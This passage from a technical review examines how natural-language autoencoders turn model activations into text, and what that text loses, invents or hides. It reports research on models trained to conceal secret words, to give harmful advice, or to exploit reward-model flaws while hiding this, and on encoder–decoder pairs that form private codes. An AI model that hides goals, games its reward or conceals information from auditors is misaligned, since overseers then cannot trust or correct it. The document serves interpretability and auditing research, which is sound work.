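Here w is the share of the wording that differs, L is the most the reconstruction can turn per unit of changed wording, σ is the random variation in the score difference between conversations, and C is a constant from the geometry. The rival descriptions in the paper's tests changed only 2 to 4 per cent of the wording, so the limit is close to chance unless L is large compared with σ. Denamganaï proposes adding a term to NLA training that rewards telling true descriptions from close rivals, which would directly train the decoder to keep similar inputs apart.

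### Facts the activation did not hold

A text can lose only information that the activation contained. Dingeto trained linear probes on single activations. Corrected for chance, their accuracy was about 6 per cent for specific facts and 18 per cent for the gist. Averaging activations over many positions raised the figure for gist to about 50 per cent, as expected if every position carries some information about the text's subject. The figure for specific facts was the same in every layer from 16 to 27.

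Dingeto concludes that many specific details were already missing from the activation, so the bottleneck did not lose them. This is plausible because a language model's later layers can retrieve a fact from the position where it appeared, so the model doesn't have to copy every fact to every position.

Another method can find some facts that a linear probe misses, at least in later layers, so the probe results don't prove that the facts were absent. For 316 false claims with a known one-word correction, Dingeto also applied the model's own output layer to its activations. The right word was among the top 50 candidates in 0.6 per cent of cases at the layer the NLA reads and in 10.1 per cent at layer 27. At every layer tested, most of the facts could not be found by either method.

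If the hour is missing from the activations, the two ferry activations are already almost parallel, so reconstruction can hardly raise their similarity. Someone who looked only at the reconstructions would wrongly conclude that the text dropped the hour.

Training a model to match an autoencoder's reconstructions of its activations can also remove facts from the activations themselves. In the earlier experiment, this happened at every training strength Dingeto tried. A reconstruction is an incomplete copy, so moving an activation towards it removes whatever the copy lacks.

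This damage would show up only in comparison with similarities measured before that training began. Comparing similarities before and after encoding would not reveal it, because once the activations of two ferries have merged, their reconstructions merge too, and the similarities match.

### Facts lost on the way into text

Measuring what the text itself loses requires facts that are definitely in the activation. Dingeto added small linear predictors to Pythia-160M during further training so that a chosen set of words from the recent text stayed readable in its activations. A newly trained probe could then detect those words reliably. When the probe and an NLA found the same share of the words, about 80 per cent of the probe's answers were right, compared with 44 to 63 per cent of the NLA's. Neither a larger decoder nor a direct reward for true statements closed the gap.

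This is better evidence of loss in the text than the audit of Qwen2.5-7B, because the words were demonstrably available. It predicts that some pairs that differ in one chosen word would get descriptions that don't reflect the difference, even though a probe could distinguish their activations.

Conversely, a detail can survive in the reconstruction even though the text gets it wrong. Dingeto trained small language models on stories made from templates, so the true content of every story was known. In one story, Mia is in a forest with a compass. The NLA's description put her in a market with a mirror. Changing "market" or "mirror" to another word lowered the score by about 0.1, so the reconstruction depended on both words even though they were false.

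This is a private code, and such codes appeared in all five ordinary training runs. To check that the codes were specific to the trained pair, Dingeto gave the descriptions to a separately trained decoder. For the parts of the story that carried a code, the share of claims that affected the reconstruction fell from 53–89 per cent to 8–23 per cent, while true claims kept their effect.

If the encoder and decoder share a private code, a forest story and a harbour story could have clearly different reconstructions even though both descriptions name the wrong place. Comparing pair similarities would show that the distinction survived, but a reader couldn't tell from the text what it was. Repeating the comparison with a separately trained decoder would reveal the code, because its reconstructions of the two stories would be more similar.

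### False statements that reconstruct well

An experiment on Qwen2.5-7B shows that an NLA's score depends little on whether its statements are true. The researchers replaced the usual starting summaries with false statements that Claude wrote about each text, and left the rest of the training unchanged. After the supervised stage, the fraction of variance explained (FVE) was 0.33, compared with 0.61 for an ordinary NLA. After reinforcement learning, it was 0.68, compared with 0.70.

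The researchers then had Claude Opus 4.8 check both NLAs' claims about 1,000 new texts. It judged 99.3 per cent of the claims from the NLA with the false start to be implausible. The ordinary NLA did better, but reinforcement learning reduced the plausible share of its claims from 21 to 7.6 per cent.

Even in the false descriptions, Claude nearly always quoted the last words of the text correctly. To test how much this mattered, the researchers trained another NLA whose starting descriptions kept only the last paragraph, which was about the end of the text. It reached an FVE of 0.67 with about two-thirds of the training. Using Qwen3-8B, Bazzani and Mossing trained a decoder on the last 12 tokens of each text, with no description, and it reached an FVE of 0.64.

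Much of the variance in an activation therefore seems to concern the immediate wording. A text bottleneck may preserve details like "the sentence breaks off after 'the'" as much as topics like "this is about ferries". The false statements could also have helped by indicating the topic. If Claude tends to invent one kind of falsehood about recipes and another about sport, the decoder can learn to use the falsehoods to distinguish the two, much as it would with a private code.

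Reinforcement learning did remove text that was the same for every input. In another run, every starting description ended with a sentence calling for the destruction of Carthage, and this sentence disappeared from the NLA's output within 100 training rounds. A constant phrase can't help the decoder tell activations apart, and it takes up space that other words could use.

These results suggest that when two passages differ in a fact, the fact's distance from the end of the text affects how well the bottleneck keeps them distinct. If two long passages share their last 12 tokens but differ in an earlier fact, a code that held only those tokens would give both the same reconstruction, and could still reach an FVE of 0.64. Random pairs wouldn't reveal the problem, since they usually end differently.

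Reading both activations at a shared final token, as advised earlier, makes this kind of merging more likely. A good test set would therefore place the same fact at several distances from the reading position and include unrelated texts with the same ending. If the centred similarity between those unrelated texts rises sharply after the bottleneck, the code holds more information about the ending than about the subject.

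### Themes, names and details

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues checked what their NLA for Claude Opus 4.6 got right about a text. A smaller model extracted the checkable claims from each description and sorted them by specificity. The texts supported about 64 per cent of the claims about themes, 28 per cent of those about named entities and 24 per cent of those about details such as quotations. Most of the false claims were still related to the text. For a passage about Korean historical records, for example, the description included a real Korean chronicle that the passage didn't mention.

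Such errors can raise or lower pair similarity. If the NLA assigns the same wrong chronicle to two passages about Korean records, their reconstructions become more alike. If it picks chronicles at random, the reconstructions differ, but for reasons unrelated to the passages. Running each activation through the NLA several times would distinguish the two cases.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues also deleted claims one at a time and measured how much the reconstruction error rose. Deleting true claims raised the error more on average than deleting false ones. Among false claims, deleting those related to the text raised it more than deleting unrelated ones. Both trends were noisy, so the rise in error is only a weak guide to whether a particular claim is true.

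This result is consistent with the finding that changing a claim seldom matters if specific claims help the decoder mainly through the gist they imply. Deleting "the ferry to Oslo" removes the ferry, the sea and Norway along with the city, whereas changing "Oslo" to "Bergen" removes only the city. If specific claims do help mainly through gist, even correct specifics in the descriptions would add little separation between two inputs with the same gist.

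Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the NLA on the last ten tokens of each text and found that claims which recurred across positions were more often true. Averaging the reconstructions from neighbouring positions might therefore make comparisons between two inputs less noisy, because recurring content would add up while false claims made at only one position would partly cancel. Nobody seems to have tried this for pairs of inputs.

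### What longer training keeps

Longer training made NLA descriptions less useful for dating books, even as reconstruction improved. In the dating test, a judge used descriptions of prose written between 1700 and 1920 to place each excerpt in one of three periods. Bazzani and Mossing found the same pattern in mathematics. Qwen3-8B had to answer problems immediately, without written working, and a judge checked whether the description of the activation just before the answer mentioned a plausible method, such as Vieta's formula.

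Although some scores declined, the NLAs got better for most of training at revealing a secret word that a model had learned to hide and at naming a concept that the researchers had added to the activations.

A short description could leave out the historical period if other words explain more of the variance. Suppose five words about the period explain 0.2 per cent of the variance, and five more words quoted from the text explain 0.5 per cent. Training then favours the quotation, even if a reader would rather know the period.

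With almost every wording of the question, Qwen3-8B dated the excerpts more accurately from descriptions of a few of its own activations than from the excerpts themselves. Text can evidently carry information about an excerpt's period, so a general limit of language can't explain why that information later declined.

Two accounts of a sea voyage, one from 1720 and one from 1900, could therefore become harder to tell apart late in training, even as the average FVE rises. This is only a prediction, because the judge scored the descriptions and nobody compared the reconstructions. It also doesn't hold for every distinction. In the tests by Lek and colleagues described earlier, reinforcement learning made the descriptions of closely matched sentences differ more. It would be worth measuring pair similarities at several points in training, separately for each kind of difference.

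Training descriptions to be more truthful can also change how similar the reconstructions of two inputs are. When Bazzani and Mossing rewarded accurate claims and penalised false ones throughout training, the descriptions contained fewer false claims but became vaguer. For example, an announcement about a Korean language programme was described as an "academic event or presentation announcement". Vague text fits more inputs, so it should bring the reconstructions of similar inputs closer together. Using the reward for only the last 50 rounds improved accuracy with little extra vagueness.

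### Describing the difference between two activations

When two activations are nearly parallel, a description of either one is mostly about what they share. Subtracting one from the other removes the shared part. In the earlier example, the hour made up 6 per cent of each ferry activation's squared length. Subtracting the ten o'clock activation from the nine o'clock one leaves only "nine" minus "ten", in which each hour accounts for half of the squared length. Rescaling this difference to the usual length multiplies it by 2.9.

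Blasi Núñez and colleagues tested whether NLAs can describe the results of such arithmetic, using the public NLAs for four models. They began with word analogies, in which "king" minus "man" plus "woman" should give "queen". From 573 word pairs they built 30,176 combinations. When they took activations at the words themselves, the descriptions named the target word in 80 to 87 per cent of cases, depending on the model, and almost never mentioned the subtracted word.

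The third word might have suggested the target without any arithmetic, as "Baghdad" suggests "Iraq". Blasi Núñez and colleagues therefore looked separately at combinations where descriptions of the third word alone never mentioned the target. The target still appeared in 77 to 82 per cent of descriptions of the combined vector. Among descriptions that mentioned neither of the two added words, 91 to 95 per cent mentioned the target.

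Analogies are an easier test than plain differences. Adding two activations and subtracting a third leaves one copy of the part that all activations share, while a plain difference cancels it. Blasi Núñez and colleagues point out that plain differences are therefore probably unlike anything the NLAs saw in training.

The test of plain activation differences used models that other researchers had finetuned to conceal a secret word, with 20 words for each original model. It ran the same neutral prompt through the finetuned model and the original, subtracted the activations and sampled four descriptions of the result. For most of the words, at least one description named the secret at some position in the prompt. The most informative positions came before the user's text. Within the user's text, success rates were mostly below 30 per cent. A few words, especially "book", appeared in the descriptions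 whatever the secret was, so a match means little without the same check on other models.

Further training on differences, with a bonus for naming the right word, helped Qwen2.5-7B more than Gemma-3-12B. For secret words not used in that training, the share of descriptions that named the secret word rose from 9.2 to 35.8 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B and from 5.9 to 10.0 per cent for Gemma-3-12B.

The method did less well when the difference was a broad habit. On three models finetuned to give harmful advice, an auditing agent that used NLA descriptions averaged a grade of 2.67 out of 5. The best rival method averaged 3.55, and an agent that could only question the models averaged 1.80. Many NLA descriptions opened with the genre and format, such as a blog-style article, and mentioned the harmful subject only in passing. General features of the text can therefore crowd out the relevant content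 even when the NLA describes a difference.

Blasi Núñez and colleagues' results suggest how to investigate a pair of similar sentences whose reconstructions have merged, although they didn't subtract one similar sentence from another. One could describe "nine o'clock ferry minus ten o'clock ferry" and then the reverse. Since the descriptions mostly mention what is added, the first should mention nine and the second ten. Adding the mean activation to each difference would restore the missing common part.

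If the right hours appear more often than other hours, the activations contained the hour and words could express it, so the ordinary descriptions must have dropped it. Failure would be harder to interpret, because the NLA might be bad at describing differences. The test also needs a control, such as the difference between two wordings of the same timetable, because rescaling magnifies trivial differences as much as important ones and an NLA writes a fluent description of either.

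### Identifying an activation and describing it

Šekrst and Geld imagine a two-part description to show how text can identify an activation without describing it correctly. The first part describes a state as responding to words such as "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the second describes it as the model deciding to soften bad news. The first part may be enough for the decoder to find the right region of activation space. If so, deleting the second part does not lower the score, and replacing it with a false account of what the state does changes the score only as far as the new words move the reconstructed vector.

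Šekrst and Geld interpret the claim-deletion results in the same way. False claims related to the text helped more than unrelated ones, as expected if the decoder responds to closeness in meaning. If the score measured truth, both kinds should have been equally useless. They add that the rate of false claims stayed roughly flat while Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their NLAs, although a score that penalised falsehood should have lowered it.

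The argument applies directly to pairs with the same gist. The two ferry activations lie in the same region, so a text that identifies the region works almost equally well for both.

The best counterevidence comes from experiments that checked descriptions against a model's behaviour. When Claude Opus 4.6 was about to complete a rhyme, the NLA's description suggested that the model planned to end on "rabbit". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues replaced the rabbit, carrots and "habit" in the description with a mouse, cheese and "house", decoded both versions, and added the difference between the resulting vectors to the model's activation. The model then switched to the new rhyme about half the time. In another case, a system prompt rewarded even numbers although the user had asked for an odd one. Changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description made the model give odd numbers more often, and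 a random vector of the same size had less effect.

Šekrst and Geld accept that such edits change the reconstruction, but they don't think this validates the original description. The added vector may have the same effect as telling the model that even numbers are penalised. The experiment would then show that the state influences the choice, but not whether the state is a belief, a copy of the task instructions or something else.

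Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rescaled the difference between the two reconstructions to a chosen length before steering with it, so their success shows that the difference pointed in a useful direction, but not that it was large. Two reconstructions could have a cosine of 0.999 and still differ in the right direction. This would reconcile the steering results with the audit, in which most changed claims hardly affected the score. It is also a reason to compare the direction of the difference before and after encoding, as the earlier test for minimal pairs does, in addition to the cosine between the two reconstructions.

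Auditing provides more evidence that NLA descriptions can be true and useful. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had automated agents investigate a model that other researchers had trained to exploit known flaws in its reward model (the system that scores its answers during training) and to hide this. Agents with an NLA could find this root cause without access to the training data, while sparse autoencoders gave no reliable help. The NLA didn't significantly increase the number of specific odd behaviours that the agents found. It mainly helped them connect a behaviour they had already seen to the general idea of reward-model flaws, so here too the NLA conveyed the theme better than the details.

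In that test, the researchers knew the right answer because the hidden aim had been planted. Šekrst and Geld object that nobody knows the right answer for a deployed model suspected of deception, where a description would matter most. They propose checking individual statements by editing them. If editing a statement doesn't change the reconstruction, the score doesn't support that statement. If the reconstruction does change, one can add the difference to the model's activation and see whether the model behaves as the statement predicts.

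The same check would work for a pair of activations from texts about ferries, one leaving at nine and the other at ten. One would change "nine" to "ten" in the description of the nine o'clock activation, decode both versions, add the rescaled difference between the reconstructions to the original activation, and ask the model when the ferry leaves. If the answer changes to ten, and adding random vectors of the same length doesn't have that effect, the decoder has kept a usable link between the word and the hour, even if the two reconstructions are almost parallel.
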